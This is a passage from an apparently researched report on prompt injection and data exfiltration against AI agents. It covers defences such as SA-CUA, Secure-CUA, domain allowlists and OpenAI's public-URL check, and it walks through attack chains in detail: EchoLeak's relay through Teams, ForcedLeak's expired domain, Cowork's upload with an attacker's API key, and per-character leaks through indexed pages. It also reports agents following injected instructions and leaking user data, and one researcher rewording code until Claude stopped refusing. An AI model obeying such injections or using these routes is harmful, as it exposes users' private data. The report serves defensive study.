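Google describes only the last two kinds as malicious, and it found few sophisticated examples of either. Many appeared to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the increase could be dozens of cases or thousands. Two measurements three months apart are also weak evidence of a lasting trend, although Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

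Both studies probably undercount injections on reputable sites. Common Crawl includes some forums and blog comments, but it skips sites that require a login or block crawlers. That excludes most of the large social networks, which are well-known sites where almost anyone can post. Both studies also began by searching for known phrases, so they would miss an injection written as an ordinary request.

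### What a site rating can still do

A reputation lookup is fast, takes little compute, and needs no language model. If a site is already known for phishing or malware, an agent has little reason to read it. Refusing to open its pages stops every injection on them, including those no classifier would detect.

Khodayari and colleagues' data suggest that a blocklist made for injections could block many of them. In their Common Crawl sample, refusing 179 hosts would remove all the operator-written injections, which are four-fifths of the total. Many injections also last much longer than a typical phishing page, which would leave time to build the list. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then.

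The other fifth, the contributors' injections, is harder to block. A blocklist would have to refuse 25 whole platforms or list some 2,000 separate pages, and the platforms' users could add more at any time. The four-fifths figure also comes from people who had no blocklist to avoid. An attacker who knows about one can move from a private site to a popular one, as in the Comet demonstration.

Some browser agents refuse to visit whole categories of site, which can make sense even if the sites themselves are safe. Banking sites had relatively few injections, so a ban on them would do little to keep hostile text away from the agent. But it would stop an agent that had read hostile text elsewhere from making a payment. The ban limits what the agent can do, so it does not depend on detecting the attack.

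All of these uses tighten the policy. Using a good rating to relax the policy is more dangerous, for example by letting an agent skip a confirmation step on well-known sites. That exception would have helped the injection in the Reddit comment.

### Labelling the parts of a page

A more precise approach is to judge each part of a page separately. On a shopping site, the operator controls the menus and the "buy" button, while customers write the reviews. Software that distinguished the two could let an agent use the shop without treating a review as an instruction.

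Information about a page's structure seems to help even if nothing enforces it. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing real injections. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when given plain text, and in 1.1% when given a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. Plain text removes the signs that a sentence was hidden or came from an unusual part of the page. The models only summarised pages and had no tools, so these rates do not show how often a full agent would be hijacked.

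In October 2026, two research groups presented systems that do enforce such labels for computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) presents SA-CUA, which, like CaMeL, has a privileged model and a quarantined model. The difficulty is that a screenshot mixes trusted and untrusted content in one unlabeled image.

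SA-CUA starts with the page's contents blacked out and uncovers only what its rules identify as trusted. A region counts as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. The time on a forum post is user-generated because the poster chose when to post, but the word "created" beside it is not. Under this definition, no one has to guess whether a region could carry an attack.

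A language model writes the rules for each type of page. Its input is the page's structure, with each piece of text replaced by its length, so an attacker's text cannot make it grant trust. In a final step, the model reads the text covered by each rule, but it can then only remove rules. Ordinary code applies the finished rules whenever the agent opens a page of that type.

If the agent needs something from a covered region, the quarantined model reads the region and returns a value that is hidden from the privileged model. Before using the value in an important action, SA-CUA checks it against a source that the attacker does not control. Suppose a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. SA-CUA works out the expected name without using the post, for instance from the privileged model's knowledge, and ordinary code compares the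 two names. An attacker can make this check fail but cannot make it accept a name of their choice.

Seip and colleagues tested SA-CUA against an unprotected agent. The table shows results with the open model Qwen3.8-27B choosing the actions. An attack counts as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs.

| Tasks | Attacks succeeding, unprotected | Attacks succeeding, SA-CUA | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, SA-CUA |
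|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can ignore the injected text (42) | 4.8% | 0% | 81.7% | 88.9% |
| Injection is mixed with text the agent needs (65) | 46.2% | 0% | 95.4% | 86.2% |
| Attacker supplies a false value (78) | 43.6% | 0% | 53.4% | 50.9% |
| Desktop tasks without an attack (36) | – | – | 58.3% | 30.6% |
| Website tasks without an attack (99) | – | – | 90.9% | 50.5% |

The results in the first three rows are impressive. An adaptation of CaMeL to computer use also stopped every attack, but it completed only 18.5% of the tasks in the second row. In the last two rows, SA-CUA's caution meant that it completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent. Some of those tasks require acting on information that the agent can't confirm elsewhere. If a user wants a laptop with a particular feature, the seller's description may be the only evidence that a laptop has it.

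The injections were in place before the agent started, and nobody revised them in response to SA-CUA, so the 0% applies only to static attacks. Newer models may need less protection against attacks like these. Seip and colleagues chose ten difficult cases and ran them on two Claude models through Anthropic's standard service, including its safety classifiers. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed all ten tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, both times sending a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague. Ten cases are too few to measure a low failure rate.

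### What a wrong label costs

If software mislabels a customer's review as the operator's text, any attacker's words in it reach the model that chooses actions, and the guarantee no longer holds. If it mislabels a menu as user-generated, the agent cannot read the menu and may fail at its task.

Seip and colleagues measured both errors on screens they had labelled by hand, 115 of them from websites. They compared SA-CUA with Untrusted Content Masking, an earlier method that shows everything except what it identifies as untrusted. When GPT-5.6-Luna wrote the rules, the earlier method left 36.7% of the user-generated free text on the websites visible and hid 4.7% of the operator's content. SA-CUA left none of that text visible but hid 56.3% of the operator's content. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote the rules, SA-CUA again left no free text visible and hid 76.9% of the operator's content.

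SA-CUA is more secure largely because regions stay covered by default when its rules miss something, whereas a gap in the earlier method's rules exposes an attacker's text. The zero was still measured on 18 web domains and 13 desktop applications, and an unfamiliar site's layout could mislead the rules. SA-CUA also deliberately exempts short items such as prices and dates, which have no room for an instruction, but a false price could still mislead the agent.

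In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) avoid the labelling problem by writing the rules themselves and assuming the rules are correct. Their system covers untrusted regions, then has a model write a short program for each action before any software reads those regions. If a user wants to copy a customer's review into a product's description, the program first specifies typing into the description field, so the review can supply the words but cannot change the field.

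A separate model finds the field on the screen, also with the untrusted regions covered. Choudhary and colleagues show why this matters with an attack on the computer-use version of CaMeL. The agent planned to upvote a post. The injection misled the model that located the button, without changing the plan, and in four of five runs the agent downvoted a different post.

Secure-CUA completed nearly as many harmless tasks as an unprotected agent (53.55% against 55.12% over 6,000 runs on four test websites), but took about three times as long. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it did better than the unprotected agent on all four sites, while in one case with Claude Opus 5 it did 13.4 percentage points worse. Choudhary and colleagues did not measure how well Secure-CUA resists attacks. They prove that it is secure under certain assumptions, including that all text an attacker controls is labeled "untrusted".

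Hand-written rules are practical for four websites but not for the whole web. Choudhary and colleagues suggest automating them with existing techniques, including Untrusted Content Masking. But that technique exposed so much free text in Seip and colleagues' test that the proof's main assumption would often be false if the rules were automated this way. Secure-CUA's small loss of usefulness is not directly comparable to SA-CUA's much larger one, because careful people wrote Secure-CUA's labels and cautious software produced SA-CUA's.

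An agent that has labels for the content within a page still needs to judge the site. SA-CUA assumes that the user has provided a list of trusted domains and contacts, because the label "written by the operator" is only reassuring if the operator is honest. The list deals with hostile operators, leaving the labels to deal with strangers who post on honest operators' sites. One of SA-CUA's checks also relies on reputation, treating the code-sharing site GitHub as an authority on which code repository is the right one, although anyone can publish there. Seip and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could in principle manipulate GitHub, but say that some tasks would be impossible without relying on it.

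Even in a page's code, it can be unclear what came from the site's operator. Many sites load advertising and visitor-tracking scripts from other companies, and browsers treat these scripts as part of the site. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examines the consequences for WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets pages offer tools directly to AI agents. In the paper's tests, a malicious script could always remove or replace the site's own tools. Giving each tool a credential that only its creator held stopped this completely. But a malicious script could still register a new tool and receive a valid credential for it, and the browser would record the site as the source of that tool, just as it does for the site's own tools.

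## Three data leaks through approved destinations: Microsoft 365 Copilot, Salesforce Agentforce and Claude Cowork

Attackers can use reputable sites to take private data out of an agent as well as to inject content into it. Between June 2025 and January 2026, security researchers published ways to steal data from three widely used products. Each product enforced a list of approved destinations, and in each case the data left through an address on that list.

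### EchoLeak: a classifier and a domain list in series

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. It searches the employee's mailbox, OneDrive files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, and adds whatever looks relevant to the model's context. This can include an email from a stranger.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that such an email could make Copilot leak anything in its context. They called the attack EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim's account. "Zero-click" means that the victim did not have to open the email or follow a link. The attack worked if the victim asked Copilot an ordinary question and Copilot retrieved the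 email while answering.

Three checks stood between the email and the attacker's server. An injection classifier examined incoming text, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a content security policy limited where the browser could load images from. A content security policy is a list of permitted domains that a web page gives the browser to enforce.

The classifier missed the email because Aim's researchers had written it as a request to the employee, with no mention of AI. Ravia says there are few realistic examples for training such classifiers. The email was dangerous because it came from outside the company and asked for information from inside it, which Ravia considers the clearest warning sign in the attack. A classifier that scores only the text doesn't account for who sent it or what else the model can read.

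The link filter had a simpler gap. It recognised only the usual way of writing a link, but the formatting language in Copilot's answers allows several. A link written another way could therefore stay in the answer and point to the attacker's site, with the stolen data in its address. The victim would still have had to click it, so the researchers used an image instead. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page, and that request delivers the data.

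At this point the content security policy blocked the browser from loading an image from the attacker's server. The policy that Ravia reproduces has 29 distinct entries, nearly all Microsoft's own services, and 11 are wildcards that cover every address under a domain. The researchers searched the listed services for one that would pass a request on. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Then they found a service in Teams that fetches any web address it receives, with no invitation needed. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server. The policy couldn't block that second request because it applied only to requests from the browser.

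*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the same sequence, including the failure of both the classifier and the domain list. Reddy and Gujral worked from public accounts and did not reproduce the attack, so their paper does not independently confirm each step. Microsoft confirmed the vulnerability and, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, said nobody had exploited it in the wild.

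The case shows why multiplying the error rates of checks in series can mislead. If a classifier misses 5% of attacks and a domain list lets 5% through, only one attack in 400 would pass both, assuming the failures are independent. That may be a fair estimate for attackers who send the same message to everyone. Aim's researchers instead found a way past each obstacle in turn, and could then combine them all in a single email. The layers slowed the researchers down, which has some value, but did not reduce the finished attack's chance of success to one in 400.

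Microsoft's fix required no action from customers. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips embedded images and the previously overlooked kinds of link from outside content. They also recommend stricter domain lists, and in a table they credit such lists with closing the gap that Teams had opened. The table's caption calls the ratings theoretical. The text beneath it refers to "our tests", but the paper reports no experiments. A stricter list would have closed the gap only if someone had known to leave Teams off it.

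A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis found another gap of this kind. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that began when the victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link containing instructions for Copilot. Copilot searched the victim's email and put what it found into an image address. Microsoft's safeguard against such images acted only once the answer was complete, after the browser had requested the image. The request went to Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from any address it receives.

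Bing was already on the domain list that Ravia published in 2025. Whatever changes Microsoft made in Teams evidently left at least one service on the list that could relay a request. Microsoft has since patched this vulnerability too and, according to The Next Web, rated it critical. Taler recommends treating any approved domain that fetches addresses supplied by users as a possible route for stolen data.

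### Agentforce: a domain that had expired

Companies use Salesforce to keep records of their customers and sales. Agentforce, Salesforce's set of AI agents, reads these records to answer employees' questions and carry out tasks. Some of the records come from strangers, because a feature called Web-to-Lead saves whatever visitors type into an enquiry form on a company's public website.

In September 2025, the security company Noma published an attack called ForcedLeak. The attacker puts an injection in a company's enquiry form, and it is stored in the company's records until an employee asks Agentforce about that enquiry. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the agent then follows the hidden instructions along with the employee's request, looks up other sales records, and sends them out inside an image address. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*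 lists customer contacts, sales pipeline details and internal communications among the data at risk.

Agentforce also had a content security policy, which would have blocked requests to servers not on its approved list. But one of the approved domains, which had "salesforce" in its name, no longer belonged to Salesforce. Its registration had lapsed, so anyone could register it. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* gives the price as $5. Noma's researchers registered the domain, and the browser then sent them the data because the domain was still on the list.

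The browser contacted exactly the domain that Salesforce had approved, but the domain had a new owner. No service relayed anything, and the attack did not depend on an unexpected feature of the approved site.

This is the only one of the three incidents in which a reputation lookup might have helped. As a tightening check, a lookup at the moment of sending could have shown that the domain was newly registered, which the list did not show. The check would not be dependable, because an attacker could register the domain and wait, or benefit from the previous owner's good rating. In the Copilot attacks, the browser contacted Teams and Bing, which any reputation service would rate highly.

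Salesforce took back the domain and began enforcing a rule called Trusted URLs on its agents' output. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that, in the Agentforce chat window, the software replaces every address not on the customer's list with a short placeholder before the answer appears. This leaves no outside image for the browser to request and no malicious link for the employee to click. The rule applies to every form of link or image, so it should not have the gap that Aim found in Copilot's filter.

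However, it is still a list of domain names. Salesforce Ben quotes Noma as saying the new controls are meant to keep trusted domains properly maintained. A customer who adds a supplier's domain will presumably still need to notice if the supplier lets the registration lapse.

Removing addresses also doesn't stop an agent from causing harm with its tools. Salesforce had dealt with some of this separately in August 2025, when it made Agentforce ask a person to confirm eight kinds of action, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* warned customers that agents would ask for confirmation more often.

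### Claude Cowork: the vendor's own API

Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent that does general office work on a user's computer. It can read the files in a folder the user gives it access to, and write programs to process them. The programs run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork by default allowed outgoing web traffic only to a list of approved domains, to guard against this kind of data theft.

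The list included Anthropic's API, which software uses to communicate with Claude. The API also accepts file uploads. Anyone with an Anthropic account can get a key, and a file uploaded with that key goes to the key owner's account.

On 14 January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which shows how an attacker could use this. In the demonstration, a user gives Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and a file found online, presented as a guide to analysing them. The file contains a hidden injection and the attacker's API key. Cowork follows the injection and uploads a loan estimate to the attacker's account without ever asking the user for approval. The estimate contains financial figures and partial social security numbers.

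PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for this demonstration. It reports that the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records by the same route in a different scenario, but gives no success rates for either model.

Johann Rehberger had already found this weakness in the ordinary Claude chat service, which can also run programs, and reported it to Anthropic on 25 October 2025. According to *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then acknowledged five days later that this had been a mistake. Rehberger suggested restricting the sandbox to communicating with the logged-in user's account. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic still hadn't fixed the problem when it released Cowork.

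Two days after PromptArmor published its attack, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and begun updating the virtual machine. Anthropic later wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The proxy, a program that checks outgoing traffic, had let the upload through because it was going to an approved domain.

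Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now describes the list as a "capability grant", because approving a domain lets the agent use every function available there. Cowork needed access to the API to run the model, but that access also allowed uploads to any customer's account.

### A rule about the account

Anthropic could not fix Cowork by removing its own API from the list of approved destinations, because Cowork does not work without it. A reputation score would not have helped either, because the legitimate requests and the stolen data went to the same server and would have received the same score.

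The repair adds a check on the credential each request carries. When a Cowork session starts, the virtual machine receives a token, a temporary credential for that session. A new proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts all traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry this token. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make the API fetch something from another address, which could have turned the API into a relay like the one in Teams.

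| Request from the virtual machine | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| To a server that is not on the list | Refused | Refused |
| To the API, with the session's own token | Allowed | Allowed |
| To the API, with someone else's key | Allowed | Refused |
| To the API, with a header that enables fetching from another address | Allowed | Refused |

Under the new rule, the proxy rejects the attacker's key even if an injection fully controls Cowork's behaviour and the request looks harmless, because the rule does not depend on estimating whether a request is malicious. The rule also inconveniences users very little, since there is ordinarily no reason to upload files to a stranger's account during a Cowork session.

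The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. An upload with the attacker's key appears on the server as the attacker uploading their own file. Only the virtual machine can identify the request as coming from someone else's session.

This repair covers only one domain. Rehberger warned that other services on the default list for Claude's chat sandbox might allow similar theft, and a session token for Anthropic's API doesn't prevent theft through those services. Anthropic also says that the standard components it used for isolation held up well, while the custom proxy it wrote failed. The repair is another custom proxy, and Anthropic has published no test results for it.

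Anthropic also says its model-level defences could not have helped in this incident, because there was "nothing anomalous" for them to catch. Rehberger's experience suggests this is too strong. His attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then refused it repeatedly, apparently because an API key in plain sight looked suspicious. He got it working again by surrounding the suspicious part with harmless code. The model could therefore detect this attack some of the time, but a persistent attacker could get around it. Rewording an injection would not get around the token rule, because it does not change whose key the injection contains.

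### Relay, ownership and function

The three incidents call for different precautions. In EchoLeak, the approved service passed the data to an unapproved server. To prevent this, whoever maintains the list of approved services has to check whether each one will fetch an address on request. Microsoft owned both Teams and Bing and still missed the problem twice, which suggests that checking thoroughly is hard for large services with many features.

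In the Agentforce leak, the domain stayed approved after Salesforce no longer owned it. This is the easiest of the faults to prevent, because registration dates are public and software can monitor them. A company can also delete allowlist entries it no longer uses. An allowlist needs a review date because the domains on it can change owners.

In the Cowork leak, the files went straight from the user's computer to Anthropic's own servers, so even a perfect check on the final server would have found nothing wrong. The files went to the wrong account on those servers, which a rule about the domain could not prevent. Superhuman's leak through Google Forms had the same problem.

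Anthropic's description of an allowlist also applies to EchoLeak, because relaying is one of the functions a domain can offer. It does not apply to the expired domain, where the approved name gave access to a server that Salesforce had never considered.

### What a list still blocks, and what it costs

Allowlists are still useful. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) notes that if an injection succeeds but the agent can't reach a domain the attacker controls, the theft is likely to fail. EchoLeak supports this, although the attack succeeded. Aim's researchers could have used any server on the internet if the content security policy hadn't forced them to search 29 entries for a service with the right flaw. The browser blocks attackers who don't have such a flaw to exploit.

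A list of approved destinations also works when nothing in the text reveals an attack. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste routine-looking instructions into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The instructions included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts. The request looked authorised because it came from the user, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would stop such an attack. One limit it names is a control on outgoing traffic, which would have blocked the upload regardless of the apparent intent.

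The protection a list gives depends on what the approved services allow, so even a short list can be weak. Rehberger's attack worked under a default setting called "Package managers only", which limited Claude to a handful of sites for downloading software. PromptArmor explains that anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, or a file on GitHub, so an injection could make an agent publish private data where the attacker can collect it. Wildcards for cloud services have a similar problem. A company might approve every address under Amazon's cloud domain because its agent needs one storage folder there, but an attacker can rent a folder under the same domain.

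PromptArmor advises approving only the exact subdomain the agent needs. It also suggests asking whether an attacker could supply their own credentials to an approved service. PromptArmor sells security assessments of AI products, so it has an interest in making allowlists sound difficult, but the leaks through Cowork and Google Forms support its specific warnings.

Narrower lists make agents less useful. A programming agent without access to npm cannot install the packages many projects need. Anthropic acknowledges in documentation quoted by Rehberger that "some advanced features may be limited" even under the package manager setting. When Salesforce made its Trusted URLs rule mandatory on 8 September 2025, administrators had to add every outside domain their agents used or risk disruption, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. They also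 have to update the list as suppliers and projects change. None of these sources reports how many tasks fail because a needed domain is missing.

More precise rules, such as Anthropic's token check, can reduce this drawback, but each service needs its own. Anthropic could write one for its own API because it controls the credentials at both ends. To protect GitHub the same way, a company would need a proxy that could tell the company's account from a stranger's and a download from an upload. Nobody can write such rules for every site a web-browsing agent might visit, so OpenAI checks a link's exact address instead of its site.

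## OpenAI's check on the exact address instead of the site

The EchoLeak and Agentforce attacks both leaked private data in the address of an image. This works because opening a web address sends the server the whole address, including everything after the domain name, and most websites log these requests. An agent that opens links by itself can leak data in the same way.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) explains how ChatGPT protects user data. Before the agent opens an address by itself, ordinary software checks whether that exact address was already public, without considering the site's reputation.

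### Two problems with lists of trusted sites

OpenAI considers restricting an agent to well-known sites helpful but not enough. One problem is that a link to a trusted domain can redirect the visitor elsewhere, so a check on the first domain alone may approve a request that ends at an attacker's server.

An earlier check in ChatGPT, called url_safe, had this weakness. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) describes how url_safe approved every address at bing.com. Bing's search results use bing.com links that forward visitors to the listed sites, and Tenable's researchers used such links to get ChatGPT to load images from their own sites. Judging by domain also failed without a redirect. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes how Rehberger got ChatGPT to send a user's recent chat history to an address under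 Microsoft's cloud storage domain, where any customer can rent space.

OpenAI's other objection is that people visit far more than the best-known sites, so a strict list produces frequent warnings, which lead to confirmation fatigue. An Anthropic study that Willison reported in August 2026 suggests that warnings may achieve little. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The requests concerned a programming agent's commands, not links. Every tester also had the same experience, so the study cannot show whether earlier requests had made them careless. Anthropic published the result to support replacing human approval with an automatic check.

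### Matching the whole address

OpenAI's replacement uses a crawler that records public addresses the way a search engine does, with no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, the software checks whether that exact address is in the crawler's index. If it is, the page or image loads. If not, the software either tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. The user can still choose to open it.

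The table applies the rule to four invented cases.

| Address the agent is about to open | In the index? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A news article the crawler has recorded | Yes | Loads automatically |
| The same address with the user's email address added | No | Another site, or a warning |
| A harmless page published five minutes ago | Probably not | Another site, or a warning |
| A recorded page on an attacker's site | Yes | Loads automatically |

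According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, once a user enters an address in the chat, ChatGPT also seems to accept it for the rest of that session.

A reputation score predicts how a site will behave, whereas a match in the index shows that the crawler had already recorded the exact address. If the crawler did so without access to the conversation, nobody could have composed the address from the conversation's secrets, even if the attacker owns the site. Under this rule, if someone bought an expired domain, as in the Agentforce leak, the agent would automatically request only addresses on it that were already public.

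OpenAI claims only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain the user's private data. The address of a public profile page, for example, may still contain the user's name, and opening the page lets the site's owner see which profile the agent looked up.

Redirects are less dangerous under this rule. An indexed link may still forward the agent to an attacker's server, but the forwarding site has no access to the conversation, so it cannot add anything from it to the new address. If an injection makes the agent write a redirect link containing a secret, the complete link is new and fails the check. OpenAI does not say in its post whether the software checks every address in a chain of redirects.

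The post also doesn't report how often agents encounter addresses outside the index, so it is unclear whether the rule causes fewer warnings than a list of trusted sites would. New pages and pages behind a login seem likely to fail the check. Sending the agent to another site spares the user a warning, but the user may lose the best source.

### How much can still leak

An injection that cannot make the agent write a new address can still influence which existing address the agent opens. Suppose an attacker has $N$ indexed pages and can see which ones the agent visits. One visit reveals at most $\log_2 N$ bits. If the order is known, $k$ visits can form $N^k$ sequences, so they reveal at most $k \log_2 N$ bits, ignoring anything the timing might reveal.

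Rehberger's example uses 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, and he points out that a larger blog probably has that many in the index already. Each visit then carries up to $\log_2 36 \approx 5.2$ bits. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or about 19.9 bits, so four visits could reveal all of it. An attacker with 1,000 indexed pages would need only two.

The check protects longer secrets better. Without it, a single address could carry a 200-character message. Sending the same message through 36 pages, one visit per character, takes 200 visits, which is slow and easier to notice.

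OpenAI published a technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, with its post. According to Embrace The Red, the paper acknowledges the trick of using one address per letter, which Rehberger described in 2023. Rehberger calls the new check a significant improvement but not a complete solution.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack that caused this kind of leak in ChatGPT. The security company reported it to OpenAI in September 2025, when ChatGPT would open an address exactly as supplied but refused to alter it. Radware sent an email containing a ready-made address for every character. When the user asked ChatGPT for help with Gmail, ChatGPT read the email and leaked private data one character at a time. Radware claims a 100% success rate for an improved version but doesn't give the number of trials.

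OpenAI fixed this on 16 December 2025. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link is in a public index or the user supplied it in the chat. An attacker therefore has to get the pages indexed before the attack, but each visit can then still leak up to $\log_2 N$ bits.

Anthropic had a similar problem with the tool Claude uses to open web pages. Willison (2026) explains that the tool accepted only exact addresses that the user had entered or Claude's search tool had returned, but it also followed links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul found this gap and built a site that offered Claude a choice of links at each step, and Claude's choices spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. None of these links had to be in an index, so the site could generate as many as it needed. Anthropic has since stopped the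 tool from following links on opened pages.

Limiting the number of visits also limits how much data an agent can leak. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) notes that ChatGPT could then open only ten addresses per prompt, which limited the paper's attack to ten characters. But ten visits, each to one of 36 pages, can leak about 52 bits, more than enough for two login codes. A much lower limit would hamper an agent that has to read many pages for a research task.

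Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, or storing the response for a few minutes so that a repeat request never reaches the attacker. This would disrupt a simple spelling scheme whenever a letter repeats. It does less to protect a short code, because an agent can still visit four different pages out of 36 in $36 \times 35 \times 34 \times 33 = 1{,}413{,}720$ sequences. If the requests also arrive out of order, the attacker learns only which pages the agent opened, but six different pages are enough to convey any four-character code of letters and digits.

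These are theoretical limits, and a real agent might make mistakes with a complicated code. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested attacks that split a secret across several requests to evade checks that examine each request separately. Splitting reduced the paper's measure of successful leaks by 73%. The attacker therefore gives up some reliability for stealth, although Radware's result suggests that the loss can be small.

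### Safe Url and Lockdown Mode

In March 2026, OpenAI presented the mechanism as Safe Url. OpenAI says most attempts to steal data from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and Safe Url is for cases where the model follows an injection instead. Safe Url then either shows the user the information that would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applies it to navigation and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and to searches and navigation in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for longer investigations.

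OpenAI says Safe Url detects when information from the conversation would reach a third party. The January rule checks only whether an address is in an index. It flags many addresses that contain nothing private, and it can approve a series of indexed addresses that together reveal a secret.

One outside test of the whole product is encouraging. *The Framing Gap* (2026) found no leaks in 48 valid trials on ChatGPT, whereas the model leaked in up to 100% of trials when the researchers used it through OpenAI's API. They could not observe what happened inside ChatGPT, so they do not attribute the difference to any particular defence. With only 48 trials, the true leak rate could also be as high as about 6%.

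OpenAI also offers a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, which *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced for organisations in February. OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. This closes the remaining leak through browsing, because the attacker cannot see which page the agent chose. But search results may be out of date, and users lose features including Deep Research, Agent Mode and file downloads.

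OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that data may still escape through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Willison approves of the design because its rules do not depend on an AI system's judgement. He also infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

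Researchers at the security company Check Point later found a way around Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can preview a web page inside a conversation, isolated from the rest of the application. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* explains that pop-up windows could escape this isolation. In the desktop app, this required no click. InfoCom's *Ευπάθεια στο ChatGPT επέτρεπε παράκαμψη του lockdown mode και πιθανή υποκλοπή δεδομένων* (2026) reports a demonstration in which a malicious custom version of ChatGPT silently sent the user's messages to an attacker's server. On 18 September 2026, OpenAI told Check Point that it had removed the permissions responsible, and Check Point confirmed that the method no longer worked. Stored web pages still sent nothing out, but data could leave through the preview, so the fault was in the application around the rule.

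### Other routes, and the page's own content

A check on addresses protects only the requests that pass through it. Before contacting a site, a computer looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), and that name can carry data. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT data leakage via a hidden outbound channel* describes a leak from ChatGPT's code environment, which OpenAI had designed to have no internet access. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* identifies the route as DNS. In the demonstration, a user entered a malicious prompt and uploaded laboratory results, and an outside server received sensitive data from them. OpenAI fixed the leak on 20 February 2026, less than a month after publishing its account of the address check.

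Sometimes other software opens the link. PromptArmor notes that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch links to preview them. If an agent posts a link containing private data, the app can send that data to the attacker without anyone clicking. Data can also travel in the body of a request, which an address check does not examine. The uploaded files in the Cowork leak were sent this way.

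OpenAI says explicitly that the check does not make a page's content trustworthy. A page that loads automatically may still contain false information, harmful instructions or an attempt to deceive the user. *Уязвимость ChatGPhish позволяет использовать ChatGPT для фишинговых атак* (2026), in the Russian security magazine Хакер, describes an example by Andi Ahmeti of Permiso Security. A user asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page. Below the summary, ChatGPT displays what looks like an official OpenAI warning about a login from a new device, with a link to the attacker's site.

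The attacker wrote that link in advance, so its address contains nothing from the conversation. The danger is that the user may believe the warning and act on it. Ahmeti reported the problem in April 2026. OpenAI first said it could not reproduce it, then marked the report as a duplicate. The problem was still unfixed when the article appeared in June. Lockdown Mode does not remove this risk either, because an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT's answer wrong.

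## Injection detectors against attackers who adapt

OpenAI's address check covers only where a request goes, so the page's text can still mislead the agent or the user. An injection detector examines that text, and in principle it could catch a fake bill or a false warning that fixed rules let through. But attackers can study detectors too, and rewrite their text until it passes.

### How a classifier learns to recognise attacks

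Most detectors start from a model like BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. These models read a passage as a whole and turn it into a list of numbers that represents its content. They are small enough that a company can run one on every email and tool result. The larger version of Meta's PromptGuard has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the models that run agents usually have billions.

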